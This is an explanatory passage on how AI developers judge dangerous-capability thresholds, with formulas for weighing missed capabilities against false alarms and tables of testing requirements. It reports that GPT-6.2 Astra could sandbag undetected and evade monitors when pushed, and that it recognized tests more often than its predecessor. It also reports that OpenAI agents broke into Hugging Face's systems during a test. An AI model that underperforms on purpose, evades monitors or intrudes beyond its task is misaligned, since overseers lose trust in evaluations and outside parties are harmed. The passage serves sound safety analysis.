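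The threshold determines whether a developer must consider other sources for a stage the model can't complete. OpenAI's first route to Critical specifies a model working "without human intervention", so a model that needs a person for one stage falls short, even if people with that skill are easy to hire. A developer can then truthfully say the model is below the threshold, even if people could still use it to cause the harm. For a threshold about helping people, the developer would have to show that attackers can't get the missing stage from any other source. OpenAI's threat analysis covers users who spread a harmful project across several accounts and tools, with each request looking harmless by itself.

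The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because an agent can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. It may run out of tokens, lack a useful tool or refuse the task. In 2024, METR advised evaluators to separate failures that a developer could easily fix from those that reflect a real limit, and to prefer continuous measures that show progress before an agent fully succeeds. METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025, has since become its main continuous measure. Developers now also try to prevent fixable failures by switching off safeguards and giving agents large budgets and many assistants, as OpenAI did with Astra.

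Better tools don't help if a model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. OpenAI therefore can't rely on its monitors to catch sandbagging, although the experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, and the company has found it better aligned than Sol overall. Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging might explain why some of Astra's biology scores fell slightly.

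Sandbagging threatens only conclusions that a model lacks an ability, because a model can't produce a working exploit by trying less hard. Memorized answers and faulty scoring can make a model look more capable than it is. After Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI tested it again on newer flaws, which addresses that risk but would not reveal sandbagging.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If a developer is 90% sure of each one and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If at most one premise can be false, the chance is 60%. To be at least 95% sure of all four, however the doubts are related, the developer would need to be about 98.75% sure of each. If one premise failed, this argument would no longer show that the harm is impossible, though it might still be.

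### What a wrong decision costs

A developer can make two mistakes. It can miss a dangerous capability and release the model with weak safeguards, or it can raise a false alarm and impose strong safeguards that the model doesn't need. Suppose a missed capability costs M, a false alarm costs F, and q is the chance that the model has reached the threshold. Strong safeguards have the lower expected cost when

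q × M > (1 − q) × F

which is the same as

q > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a capability and adding unneeded safeguards are equally bad, the developer should add the safeguards when the chance that the model has reached the threshold is above 50%. If missing a capability is 9 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. A developer can therefore reasonably act on "we can't rule it out" while still thinking that the model is probably below the threshold.

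False alarms do cause harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Defenders are among those most affected, because to fix a flaw properly they often need to write a small exploit that proves it is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits with its standard safeguards, and 92% under a programme for approved security professionals. For requests to simulate an attack to test defences, the figures were 7.4% and 77%. If Astra had been below the threshold, everyone outside that programme would have lost this help for little benefit.

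A model with a missed capability can do damage before release. In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen security. This is one reason to require safeguards during development at the Critical level, since it may be too late to secure the test environment after the final test results arrive.

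Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. A developer can relax safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and users recover most of what they lost, but it can't retrieve a model that someone has stolen or that it has released for download. Less burdensome measures, such as monitoring internal use, therefore make sense at a much lower probability that the model has crossed the threshold than a long delay does. OpenAI introduced monitoring in August, when it could not rule out the Critical level, and settled the classification 25 days later.

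### From costs to confidence

The cut-off determines how much testing a developer needs to rule out a capability. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that the model has reached the threshold at 20% and needs to get it below 1%. If the model fails every run of the full chain, the number of runs needed depends on how often a model at the threshold would succeed.

| Success rate of a model at the threshold | Consecutive failures needed |
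|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 31 |
| 1% | 320 |

The calculation assumes that the test would draw out the ability if the model had it. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a model at the threshold would fail every run, because it was sandbagging or because the testers had overlooked an important tool. However many runs fail, the developer can't get the chance that the model is dangerous below about 2.4%:

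(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

To reach 1%, it would first have to reduce the chance of such a hidden ability to about 4%. At that point, different tools, other testers or checks for sandbagging would be a better use of money than more runs of the same test.

### How much margin to leave

A safety margin means acting before the evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold. An earlier (May 2025) version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its weaker safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Google's tracked levels have a similar purpose. The EU code requires the margin to reflect uncertainty in the risk assessment and in how well the safeguards work.

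Part of the margin has to cover measurement error. Astra succeeded on 32 of 41 debugging tasks, a rate of 78% with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 89%. If the indicative threshold were 85%, Astra's score would be below it, but its true success rate could easily be above it. To confidently rule out High on this test, a developer would need a lower score or many more tasks.

The margin must also cover progress made before the next assessment. On Zero Energy, a margin based on completed runs would have given no warning of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. For a chain like this, developers need to base the margin on a measure that changes earlier, such as progress through the stages or success on easier ranges. They also need to repeat the assessment when they improve the model's tools or give it a larger budget, because either change can make the model more capable without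 new training.

Competition can reduce the margin developers are willing to keep. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. If a similar model is already available without safeguards, holding back a new one prevents less harm, but its developer loses just as much from the delay. This makes M smaller in the formula and raises the probability at which safeguards seem worthwhile. Each developer could follow this reasoning correctly, and all of them could still end up leaving too little margin.
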